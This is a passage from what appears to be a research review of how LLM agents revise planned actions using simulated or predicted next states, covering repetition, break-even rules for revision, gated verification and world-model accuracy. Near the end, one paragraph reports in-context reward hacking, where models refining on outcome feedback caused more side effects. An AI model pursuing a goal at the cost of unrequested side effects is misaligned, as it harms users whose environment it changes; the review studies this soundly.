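Only the instruction not to repeat raised the success rate, by four tasks out of 24. Gumaan argues that the instruction isn't a remedy for repetition, but the free runs don't establish this. On matched tasks, the instruction lowered exact repeats by 17 points and the description lowered them by 14, and both estimates are compatible with no change. The argument against the instruction therefore rests only on the log-probabilities. Fewer repeats did not mean more solved tasks, most likely because the model was too weak to use the steps it saved. In 18% of its actions, it wrote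 ordinary prose where the harness required a call.

### Whether the effect carries over to SimRollout

SimRollout's second prompt also quotes the draft in full, so the same tendency could make a model keep a draft that the simulator has shown to be bad. Nobody has measured corrective gain in SimRollout, and there are reasons to expect a different result.

Copying the draft isn't always harmful, because the model is supposed to return a good draft verbatim. A tendency to copy would lead the model to introduce fewer errors but also correct fewer, so the net effect would depend on what share of the drafts were good.

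The actions are also much shorter. A Sokoban move is a single word that already appears in the list of available actions. If the figure of about one nat per token held, quoting the word would make it roughly 2.8 times as likely, which would matter little unless the model already gave several moves similar probabilities. The longer plan and the reasoning around it would probably influence the model more than the move itself.

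Banning a plan everywhere because it failed once would be a mistake in Sokoban. In the level worked through earlier, "left, down, right" failed from the starting position but was the winning plan one move later. A harness could instead ban a plan only in the state where it failed. Describing the draft's result without quoting the draft seems more promising, particularly if the model could answer "keep" to accept a good draft instead of reproducing it from memory.

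It is also uncertain whether the effect holds in larger models. Gumaan tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters, whereas the smallest model in the SimRollout comparison has seven billion. Within the SmolLM2 family, the effect was smaller in larger models, and a straight line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. But that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model is left out at a time, and Gumaan advises against relying on it. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) has since extended the measurement to game moves, using the default models of RAGEN, a system that trains small models on games including Sokoban.

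The problem seems to fade in larger models. *TIDE* (2026) measured how often agents repeated mistaken actions despite negative feedback. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a loop rate of 32% in FrozenLake. Larger models in the same family looped significantly less, and the DeepSeek and Gemini models had negligible rates in all five environments. A low loop rate doesn't prove that the tendency to copy has gone, since a large model might still have it but use the feedback to override it.

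*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) also found loops in an agent working on a mechanical puzzle. Conditions with more loops had lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.69, and noisier observations were associated with fewer loops. This may be because observations vary the prompt as well as inform the agent, and an agent that reads the same text again is likely to do the same thing again.

### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

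Large models repeat themselves too, though the evidence comes from answering questions rather than acting in an environment. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a solver up to ten rounds of feedback on each wrong answer. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback using the correct answer, a worked solution where one existed, and all the solver's earlier attempts. It explained what was wrong, and the harness masked the final answer in the feedback. The solvers were Llama-3.3-70B from 2024 and four models from 2025: Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking.

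All five models improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below their target accuracy. The target is the score an ideal solver would get by making full use of the feedback, allowing for some of that feedback being poor. Even the best models ended 15–25% below the target on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. No model scored above 20% when multiplying five-digit numbers as though they were in base 16.

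Detailed feedback did help. With explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-4-Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME 2024. That is 26.7 points, or eight of the 30 problems, more than when the harness reported only that its answer was wrong.

The multiple-choice tests show most clearly that the solvers were repeating themselves. Questions in MMLU-Pro have at most ten options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would reach the right one within ten attempts, even if it used nothing from the feedback except that its answer was wrong. Both versions of Claude 3.7 still left questions unsolved, so unless their answers were unreadable, they must have chosen rejected options again. Jiang and colleagues observed that models often stayed with the one or two options they had chosen first, even after the feedback had ruled them out.

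To find out whether the feedback was to blame, they had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved. With extended thinking, the model had failed to use clear and accurate feedback in 63% of these cases on MMLU-Pro, 72% on the trivia questions, 86% on GPQA and 100% on AIME. Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels in a sample. Some of the groups are probably tiny, since the GPQA percentages match six questions out of seven.

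Jiang and colleagues then looked for a cause:

- **Confidence** gave mixed results. The average probability of the tokens in a model's first answer did not predict how much it would improve. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked repeatedly, did. Models improved less on questions where they kept giving the same answer.
- **Familiarity** made no consistent difference. Llama-3.3 was no more stubborn about people and things with popular Wikipedia pages.
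- **Length of reasoning** had almost no correlation with resistance.
- **The questions themselves** were not the cause either, since different models got stuck on different ones.

The link with semantic entropy is plausible but nearly circular, because a model that gives the same answer every time is by definition likely to give it again. More than 95% of the models' replies also included statements that the model understood the feedback and was willing to change, so what a model writes about its mistake is poor evidence that it will act differently.

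Forcing the model to vary its answers helped somewhat. Raising the sampling temperature each round made little difference, because the answers became more varied but not more correct. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already marked wrong worked better. This is a ban like Gumaan's, applied to answers instead of strings. Such a ban doesn't ensure that the new answer is better, and scores still fell short of the target.

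The prompts contained every earlier wrong answer, so copying may have contributed to the plateau. Jiang and colleagues could have tested this by removing the wrong answers and keeping the feedback, but they did not. In the newer *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), feedback also helped a great deal, but the larger of two models still left 11% of problems unresolved after receiving it.

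### The same error under another name

A model may also fail to notice an error because the error is in its own reply. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue. The simplest error was the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. If a model corrects this error in the user's message but not in its own reply, the failure can't be due to a lack of knowledge.

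Tsui calls the difference the blind spot and defines it as 1 minus the ratio of the two accuracies. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without built-in reasoning. The table gives the models' average accuracy after each kind of error and after the harness added the word "Wait" to the end of the faulty reply.

| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | The model's reply, plus "Wait" |
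|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| GSM8K with an error inserted | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Mathematics with errors made by other models | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in a user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply. The effect of "Wait" suggests that the models could have corrected most of these errors but didn't begin a correction. Tsui attributes this to training data that seldom includes self-corrections. Reasoning models, whose training data contains many of them, had little or no blind spot.

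Tsui planted the errors, so the 64.5% doesn't measure how many of their own mistakes models overlook in practice. When three models with seven or eight billion parameters were shown mistakes they had really made, presented as a user's, they corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. So for most real mistakes, attributing the mistake to a user isn't enough. The model either lacks the ability to find the error or needs evidence it doesn't have, and an observed next state can supply evidence.

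The comparison also changes whether the model gets a new turn, as well as who appears to have made the error. The model can respond to an error in the user's message in a new turn, but it has to interrupt itself to correct one in its own reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the two effects. A revision always happens in a new turn, and SimRollout presents the draft as an "example response" without saying who wrote it. Revision is therefore closer to correcting a user's error, and the blind spot should matter less there than the headline figure suggests. Relabelling doesn't necessarily prevent repetition, though. In one of the prompt formats that Jiang and colleagues tried, the solver's earlier answers appeared as user messages, and the plateau hardly changed.

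*The Self-Correction Illusion* (June 2026) found that models flagged an error in their own earlier work more often when the prompt attributed it to someone else. Telling a model to distrust itself helped less than this relabelling. The gains were mainly in standard instruction-tuned models, and models that already found their errors had little room to improve. Each setting had only 30 cases.

Recent models can overturn their own decisions. *SIRIS* (2026) had thirteen models judge whether recommendations from an imperfect simulator were still valid, then review their own judgements. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 of its choices, and its score rose by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 but gained only one point, because it changed almost as many right choices to wrong ones.

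## When to keep the draft and when to replace it

Like GPT-5.6 Terra's review of its own judgements, revising a planned action after seeing the next state can fix bad drafts and spoil good ones. Whether revision improves results overall depends on how often each happens and on how many drafts were right to begin with.

### The break-even rule

With A for the share of drafts that are right, the earlier formula for accuracy after revision is

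A(1 − e) + (1 − A)c

The first term counts the right drafts that survive, given the error-introduction rate e, and the second counts the wrong drafts that revision repairs at the correction rate c. Subtracting A leaves a change of (1 − A)c − Ae, which is positive only if

c/e > A/(1 − A)

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derived this rule and credits Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, with deriving it independently. The right-hand side grows quickly as drafts improve. Suppose revision repairs 30% of wrong drafts and spoils 5% of right ones, so that c/e is 6:

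| Draft accuracy | Ratio c/e needed | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.788 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.885 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.918 |

With 1,000 drafts and an accuracy of 0.90, revision repairs 30 of the 100 wrong drafts and spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, a net loss of 15. At an accuracy of 0.95, even a model that repaired every wrong draft would lose accuracy if it spoiled more than one right draft in 19. Zhang points out that this matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

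The break-even accuracy is c/(c + e), or 0.857 in this example. If the two rates stayed the same, each round of revision would close 35% of the remaining distance to that figure, from above or below. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models repeated revision in a similar way. In practice the correction rate probably falls after the first round, since the remaining errors are the ones the model has already failed to fix.

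Scores before and after revision aren't enough to work out how often a model repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of revision without feedback. Reitich shows that it could have repaired anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers, while spoiling between 8 and 17 right ones. When the harness let GPT-4 revise only its wrong answers, the score rose to 195, so in that case it must have repaired four.

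### Why the rule is harsher for agents

An agent that completes half its tasks may still draft the right action most of the time. If a task takes ten moves and any wrong move ruins it, an agent that succeeds half the time must get about 93.3% of its moves right, because 0.933 to the tenth power is about 0.5. At that accuracy, c/e has to exceed 14, whereas at 50% accuracy per move it would only have to exceed 1.

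At the rates in the table, revising every move would lower the accuracy per move from 93.3% to 90.6% and the task success rate from 50% to 37%. Applying the formula to whole tasks would wrongly predict a rise in the success rate to 62.5%. If the agent corrects 30% of its bad moves, it can spoil no more than about 2% of its good moves and still break even.

This is close to a worst case. Most wrong moves in ALFWorld and many in Sokoban waste only a step, so a spoiled draft often does little damage. The calculation also assumes that moves succeed or fail independently. Still, it suggests that an agent that revises at every step needs a much lower error-introduction rate than its success rate implies. SimRollout's instruction to return a good draft verbatim is meant to prevent such errors.

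### Rates measured without outside feedback

*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested self-correction on college-level materials science questions. Five models without built-in reasoning, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, answered each question, looked for problems in the answer and then revised it. Revision made 342 answers worse and 233 better, a net loss of 2.1 points.

Judging by the published accuracies, about 67% of the first answers were right. The models therefore changed roughly 10% of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected roughly 14% of their wrong answers. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 1.4, below the 2.0 needed under the rule. At these rates, revision would have helped only a model whose first answers were right less than about 58% of the time. The loss in accuracy also shrank as the questions got harder, from 2.6 points on easy questions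 to 1.1 on hard ones, as expected from the rule.

In 70% of the spoiled answers, the model had criticised something correct. Only 9% came from needless changes to rounding or precision. When the models could run Python code instead, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.7 points for four of the five and stayed almost the same for GPT-4.1.

Liu and Meng measured the rates for newer models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of yes-or-no questions. Repeated self-correction raised the accuracy of o3-mini by 3.4 points and of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6, and did not change that of o4-mini. GPT-5 and four other models lost accuracy. (This adds up to eight models, although the number in the abstract is seven.) Only the models with an error-introduction rate below 0.5% avoided losses.

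That boundary describes these models and doesn't follow from the rule. At 95% accuracy, an error-introduction rate of 0.5% still requires a correction rate above 9.5% for revision to help. Liu and Meng also lowered the error-introduction rate directly, from 2% to zero, by prompting GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, to verify its answer before changing it. With this prompt, revision raised accuracy by 0.2 points instead of lowering it by 6.2. The original loss presumably built up over several rounds, since a 2% rate can lower accuracy by at most 2 points per round. The gain was small, and Liu and Meng suspect that raising the correction rate takes training.

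### What added information does to the two rates

Seeing the true next state should help a model tell bad drafts from good ones, so that it replaces more of the bad ones and keeps more of the good ones. But extra material in the prompt can also make both rates worse. Reitich had small open-weight models solve 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again with another model's worked solution in the prompt.

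| Model solving the problems | Solution supplied by | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Llama 3.2 | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 34.6%, 85.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 83.8%, 67.4% |

Reading the weaker model's work hurt the better model far more than it helped. A predicted next state from a poor world model could do similar harm. An exact simulator produces correct states, but the language model can still misread them or give weight to irrelevant parts.

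In a second experiment, Reitich asked a model to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the program, and 100 when the prompt also included material written by Mistral. The experiment shows that adding context to a revision prompt can make a model break more working programs, but not whether the same material would help it repair broken ones.

The rates also change with the mix of tasks. When Reitich predicted accuracy on problems of one difficulty using rates averaged over all difficulties, the average error was about 7 points. Using separate rates for each difficulty cut it to about 4. Rates c and e measured on easy levels may therefore not hold on hard ones.

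### Revising only when a trigger fires

A gate can keep good drafts away from revision altogether. Suppose it sends a share h of the wrong drafts and a share f of the right drafts to be revised. Accuracy becomes A(1 − fe) + (1 − A)hc, and revision helps if

(h/f)(c/e) > A/(1 − A)

The gate multiplies the ratio by h/f. With the rates from the first table and an initial accuracy of 0.90, revising every draft lowered accuracy to 0.885. A gate that flags 80% of wrong drafts and 20% of right ones would instead raise accuracy from 0.90 to 0.915, and a perfect gate would raise it to 0.93. A gate that selects drafts at random would reduce the loss but could not produce a gain. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the selected drafts are as easy to repair as the rest, when they are often harder.

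*Reflection or Re-Generation* (2026) tested a perfect gate, which sets an upper limit on how much any gate can help. It told five models which of their answers to four-option questions were wrong, without giving the right answer. All five did better than when they judged their own answers, by between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o). How often a model then found the right answer also varied. Guessing among the three remaining options would correct about a third of the errors, so a perfect gate can look useful even with a model that cannot work out the right answer.

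The check that decides whether to revise a draft can itself be wrong. Some programs for correcting code write their own tests and revise the code whenever a test fails, so a faulty test makes them rewrite correct code. *ExeCRE* (2026) reduced these false alarms by discarding tests derived from programs it rated as unreliable. Its accuracy did not fall in the early rounds, whereas a rival method's accuracy stayed below its starting point throughout.

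Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Farther and Smarter*, trained a gate for an agent that tells a robot how to assemble boards from interlocking pieces. The agent was LLaVA-1.5-13B, a 2023 model that takes images as input, further trained on the task. The gate, a small neural network, used the model's internal activations to estimate how likely each draft was to match what an expert would do. If the estimate was high enough, the robot carried out the draft. Otherwise the agent looked ahead and revised it.

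The gate cut the time per step to 10.8 seconds, compared with 19 to 22 seconds when the agent revised every draft. It made little difference to the success rate, which suggests that revision had not been spoiling many good drafts. If it had, keeping the high-confidence drafts should have raised the success rate noticeably. The look-ahead in this system included an estimate of progress towards the goal, which may already have kept the agent from abandoning good drafts.

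### Looking for evidence that the draft is wrong

A gate can also investigate a draft before deciding. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) introduces BlackSwan, a procedure that does this without running the draft. Its main test was AppWorld, a simulated set of nine applications in which an agent sends messages, makes payments and manages files by writing code. BlackSwan lets the agent read freely but holds back any action that would change something.

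The agent first states what the action should accomplish. It then lists specific ways the action could be wrong, tying each to a particular value in the code. It looks for evidence only after finalizing the list, either in what it has already read or through further read-only calls. If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the agent must draft a replacement. If the replacement would also change something, it goes through the same check.

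Oh and colleagues give the example of splitting a dinner bill among the people who attended. An agent can confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who cancelled by message. It would miss this mistake if it looked only for evidence supporting the charge, but would find the message if it suspected that some guests didn't come.

With Qwen3.5-27B, a February 2026 model, BlackSwan solved 84.7% of AppWorld's harder tasks and ReAct solved 58.4%. ACCORD, a method that checks whether the conditions for an action hold, solved 63.5% in Oh and colleagues' reimplementation and 69.8% in its original paper. With the model's reasoning mode off, BlackSwan solved 81.5%, ReAct 48.0% and ACCORD 55.0%. ACCORD improved to about 69% when given more worked examples, so its disadvantage in that comparison was partly due to prompting.

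An ablation with reasoning off separated two parts of the design. The figures are success rates on the harder tasks.

| What the agent asks | Writes its list before testing | Keeps the list implicit |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must hold for this action to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking how the action could be wrong made a difference only when the agent had to commit to its suspicions before seeing the outcome. Otherwise, it may raise only the concerns it expects to dismiss. SimRollout's second prompt asks about correctness and progress after the model has seen the outcome, so it is closer to the versions that made no difference.

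BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, while ACCORD rejected 8.4%. BlackSwan's high rate would be a problem if many of the rejected drafts were good, but Oh and colleagues don't report how many were. The best available evidence is how often each method rejected the action that ends a task. BlackSwan rejected it at least once in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones, while ACCORD did so in 1.8% of failed tasks and 4.1% of successful ones. These rates are not exactly the h and f of the formula, because a task that a rejection saved from failure counts as a success. But they suggest that BlackSwan's final check separates good drafts from bad ones fairly well and that ACCORD's does not.

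On three of the four models Oh and colleagues tested, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as ReAct but cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much. It helps little when the drafts are already good. Qwen3.5-27B solved 98.8% of the ALFWorld games in unfamiliar rooms with ReAct alone and 99.5% with BlackSwan, a difference of about one game.

### Why one simulated draft may be too little

A gate can reject a bad draft, but the agent still needs a better one. Sokoban has 64 possible three-move sequences, and finding that "left, down, right" runs into a wall rules out only that sequence and gives at most a clue about the other 63.

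ReSim, the search procedure that Yu and colleagues use to produce training data, tries many drafts instead. At each step, a rollout model writes a set of plans, and the harness runs them all in the real environment to get the true resulting states. A value model estimates how promising each result is. A third model then summarises the plans and their outcomes, compares them and chooses the next action.

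In Sokoban, Yu and colleagues ran 16 plans of up to five moves at every step. In ALFWorld, they ran 24 plans of up to two actions. Two actions are enough to walk to a drawer and open it, so the agent could look inside up to 24 places before using a real step. ReSim, which used DeepSeek-V3 to make the final choices, solved 87.7% of ALFWorld games, 33 points more than the same model solved with ReAct. On Sokoban, the difference was 39 points.

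These gains are far larger than SimRollout's, but they don't isolate the value of seeing next states, because ReSim also has many more drafts to choose from and a separate model to score them. The rollout and value models were versions of Qwen2.5-32B that Yu and colleagues had trained on DeepSeek-V3's play in these games, and the baseline used neither. A fairer baseline would give DeepSeek-V3 the same plans without their outcomes or scores.

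Solving small Sokoban levels with a simulator hardly requires a language model. A walled 6×6 level with one box has at most 16 free squares, so the player and box have at most 240 possible arrangements. An ordinary search program could try them all almost instantly and solve every solvable level. ReSim's near-perfect score on Sokoban shows that search with a simulator works, which was already fairly clear.

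In the robot experiments, estimating progress toward the goal seemed to help more than considering several futures, though the comparison is rough. Yang and colleagues compared their system with the earlier ReflectVLM, which shows the agent a picture of a single predicted outcome and lets the agent judge it. After one round of training, ReflectVLM completed 56.6% of tasks. A version of the newer system that also looked at one future, but received an estimate of how much closer that future came to the goal, completed 79.4%. Considering several futures raised this to 81.2%, or about nine more successes in 500 attempts.

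So the estimate of progress seems to have mattered much more than the number of futures, though Yang and colleagues also trained the two systems differently. Neither a good estimate nor more futures can make up for poor drafts. One tree search took its values from an expert with full knowledge of the simulator, but its candidate actions came from a pretrained model. It completed only 24% of tasks and needed more than six minutes per step.

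### What the outcome leaves out

Revision can correct a mistake only if the prompt reveals it. Suppose a harness ran the dinner-bill action in an exact copy of the applications. Every payment request would go through, including the one to the guest who cancelled, and the next state would look like success. The message that shows the mistake was there before the action and is unrelated to its outcome. BlackSwan can find that message because it searches the current state.

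BlackSwan lets an action proceed if the remaining suspicions depend on what the action will do, since read-only calls can't settle them. Simulating the draft in a copy of the environment could settle many of these suspicions, so the two methods would complement each other.

BlackSwan and ACCORD both have trouble with omissions, because when an agent forgets a required change, there is no draft to simulate or doubt. Omissions were the most common error in AppWorld for every method, and the main chance to catch them came when the agent tried to declare the task finished. BlackSwan still left 16 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 25 for ACCORD.

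Side effects are a more serious problem, because revision can make them worse. If the prompt shows only whether a draft moved the model closer to the goal, the feedback favours drafts that reach the goal even when they harm something the prompt leaves out. Pan, Jones and colleagues called this in-context reward hacking in 2024. They found that side effects increased when language models of that time refined their behaviour using feedback on its outcomes.

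That result is old, and newer models may behave differently. The AppWorld experiments are more recent and more encouraging. Oh and colleagues counted collateral changes, meaning changes the user hadn't asked for, and BlackSwan made fewer than ReAct and 26% fewer than ACCORD. But the procedure is different. In BlackSwan, the agent looks for harm, while the refinement Pan and colleagues studied was meant to improve the outcome.

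An exact simulator could reveal side effects, because the harness can compare the whole environment before and after the draft and list every difference, including those the agent would never see on its screen. SimRollout shows the model only the states it would normally read and asks whether they are closer to the goal. A full list would make the prompt longer, and extra context can spoil good drafts, as it did with Reitich's programs. It would be sensible to list only changes outside the part of the environment the task concerns, and to measure the error-introduction rate with and without the list.

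## Using a predicted next state instead of an observed one

An exact simulator could reveal an action's side effects as well as its result, but many actions don't have one. A shopping agent can't complete a purchase, look at the result and go back, and few companies let outsiders run a copy of their website. Some actions are repeatable but too slow to try out first, such as training a machine-learning program for several hours. In these cases, the harness can still run the same loop with a next state predicted by a model.

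### The fixed-information ceiling

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how much a predicted next state can help. The agent has written several programs and must choose one to run. Let X be everything the agent has before it chooses: the task, a report on the data, and the programs. Let η_k(X) be the probability, given X, that program k would score best if the agent ran them all. A world model reads X and writes a prediction. The agent then reads both and chooses program k with probability π_k(X).

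The proof assumes that, given X, the prediction is independent of the real outcomes. This holds whenever the world model has only X to work from, however large it is and however long it reasons. The probability of choosing the best program is then

Σ_k π_k(X) η_k(X) ≤ max_k η_k(X)

The left side is a weighted average of the η_k, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The right side is the accuracy of an ideal chooser that reads X and picks the most likely winner without predicting anything. Lee and colleagues call this the fixed-information ceiling. Running the action removes the assumption, because an observed next state depends on the real outcome. Any test in the real environment that uses fewer resources, such as training a program on a small part of the data, also removes it, and Lee and colleagues count such tests as execution too.

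The ceiling depends only on the information available, and a real model may perform far below it. In Sokoban, the board and the rules determine every outcome, so the ceiling is 100% and every failure is an error of calculation. Predicting that a wall will block a push adds no information, but it may still stop the agent from making the push. Training a world model on recorded transitions similarly brings the agent's choices closer to the ceiling without raising it.

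In Lee and colleagues' own domain, language models perform well below the achievable accuracy. When asked which of two programs would score better, GPT-5.1 was right 58.8% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 61.5%, both with reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, scored 53.1% with reasoning and 52.8% without. A model of the same size, trained on the results of real runs, reached 71.5% on pairs in which both programs were new to it, so the inputs must have contained a good deal of information that the models without this training failed to use.

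### A book in one of four drawers

When an object is hidden, the available information limits how much a predicted next state can help. Suppose a book is in one of four closed drawers, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The agent plans to open drawer 1, and the harness shows it a next state. If the book appears in that state, the agent keeps its plan. Otherwise, it switches to drawer 2.

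| Next state shown to the agent | Chance that the drawer it opens holds the book |
|---|---|
| None, so it keeps the draft | 40% |
| The true contents of drawer 1 | 70% |
| A guess sampled from the probabilities | 34% |
| The likeliest guess, which is "empty" | 30% |

Showing the agent the true contents of drawer 1 raises its success rate by 30 points because it then switches only when the drawer is empty. A sampled guess shows the book 40% of the time, independently of where the book is, so the agent succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.34. The most likely guess is always that the drawer is empty, so the agent always switches to a drawer less likely to hold the book.

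Guessing "empty" does the most harm, even though it is right 60% of the time and a sampled guess is right 52% of the time. The harm comes from treating a guess as an observation. An agent that ignored the guess, or received the probabilities instead of a single outcome, would stay at 40%, the maximum here.

### How accurate predicted states are

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models predict next states in five text environments: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (school science experiments), TextWorld (text adventures), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and StableToolBench (replies from software tools). A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly, including whether the task had succeeded. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for two 2025 models that saw three examples, and for a 2024 model that Li and colleagues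 trained on tens of thousands of recorded episodes.

| Environment | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 67.1 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| ScienceWorld | 49.4 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 44.3 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | 65.9 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

Exact matching counts a correct description as wrong if the wording differs. The zeros on StableToolBench are mostly due to the many forms a tool's reply can take.

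In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, Li and colleagues gave the world model the simulator's own description of the initial state, which they say can include things the agent can't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The 99.9% accuracy on ALFWorld is therefore consistent with the drawer example, where nobody could predict the contents that well without being told. A world model that has read the contents can pass real information to the agent, much as an exact simulator would, so the ceiling for the agent's inputs no longer applies. This is a fair test of whether a language model can keep track of a changing room, but it doesn't show what a predictor could do for an agent in a house that nobody has described to it.

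### How errors build up over several steps

If the agent drafts a plan, the world model has to predict each state from its own previous prediction. Lee and colleagues prove that the resulting error in an action's estimated value is at most Hε plus the error in evaluating the final state, where H is the number of steps and ε is the largest possible error in one step, measured as a difference in probabilities.

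If errors are independent, a world model that is right 99.87% of the time, as the trained Qwen model was on ALFWorld, has roughly a 96% chance of getting 30 steps in a row exactly right. At the ScienceWorld accuracy of 98.6%, the chance is about 66%. On WebShop, the chance of getting even ten steps exactly right is only about 10%.

Many of these errors are harmless. For example, a predicted product page can show the wrong price for an item that the agent was never going to buy. Li and colleagues had seven agents play whole episodes inside the trained world model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. On average, the replayed actions' success rate was 96% of the agents' normal success rate on ALFWorld, 91% on ScienceWorld, 92% on TextWorld and 67% on WebShop.

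The main problem on WebShop was search results, which the world model could not predict because they depend on the shop's catalogue. When the episodes started from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

This ratio can be high even when the world model predicts false successes, though. On ScienceWorld, GPT-4-turbo appeared to complete 50.0% of tasks inside the world model, but the same actions completed only 36.6% in the real environment. Since its normal success rate was 36.8%, the ratio was still 99%. An agent that relied on the predictions would have treated many failed tasks as complete.

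A predicted next state is best suited to looking one action ahead, because each extra step with a world model takes more computing and makes the final state less reliable. With an exact simulator, extra steps only add computing, and SimRollout benefits when the simulator shows that the third move of a Sokoban plan fails.

### Checking a purchase before making it

In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used the trained world model to check purchases in WebShop, which the agent can't undo because checkout ends the episode. Before each checkout, the world model predicted the outcome. The agent completed the purchase only if the model predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping. The columns give the success rate by the maximum number of checks per episode.

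| Agent | No checks | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.1% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

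Every agent did better with checks at every limit, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The individual gains are less certain. Claude's scores are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 tasks, so its gains would be one to four purchases. More checks didn't reliably help. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's prompt and lead it into behaviour that the world model wasn't trained on.

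This prediction probably helped because of its verdict, not its description of the page after checkout. The world model had been trained on 70,000 WebShop episodes and their outcomes, so it had learned which purchases tend to satisfy a request. The agents had no such training. Blocking the first checkout without giving a reason would also give the agent more time to shop, but the experiment didn't include that control.

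### Imagining the outcome with the same model

A harness can prompt the agent's own model to predict the next state instead of using a trained world model. *COMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this as a baseline for a training method and called it Imagine-and-Act. The model proposes an action, predicts the state one step later, then chooses its final action with that predicted state in the prompt.

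Each success figure is the average of six scores from ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop and StableToolBench. The prediction score measures how well each model predicted the facts that an action changed, ignoring everything that stayed the same. The Qwen3 models date from 2025 and the others from 2026.

| Model | ReAct | Imagine-and-Act | Gain in points | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.83% | 70.78% | 2.95 | 89.1% |
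| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.77% | 74.13% | 3.36 | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.18% | 59.58% | 3.40 | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.69% | 25.00% | 8.31 | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.32% | 15.85% | 3.53 | 26.7% |

All five models improved on all six scores. This is good evidence that the procedure helps, even though the results have no error bars. Lee and colleagues' theorem implies that the procedure can't have helped by adding evidence.

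The prediction step may have helped by making the model think through a consequence, or just by giving it a second call. I doubt that the content of the predictions explains the whole gain, because Qwen3-4B predicted changes very poorly and still gained slightly more than GPT-5.4, whose predictions were mostly right. But Qwen3-4B also had many more failures left to fix, so the comparison isn't conclusive. As with SimRollout, there was no control that gave the model a second call without the next state.

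These results also weaken the case that SimRollout's large ALFWorld gains depended on seeing hidden objects. True next states cut failures there by 28% for GPT-4o and 30% for GPT-4.1. Imagined ones cut them by 21–22% for GPT-5.4 and about 11% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models are too different for a direct comparison, but GPT-5.4 achieved much of the same reduction without any new information. Both GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash may have learned in training where people tend to keep books, and the extra call may lead them to use that knowledge.

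### Generated and simulated images

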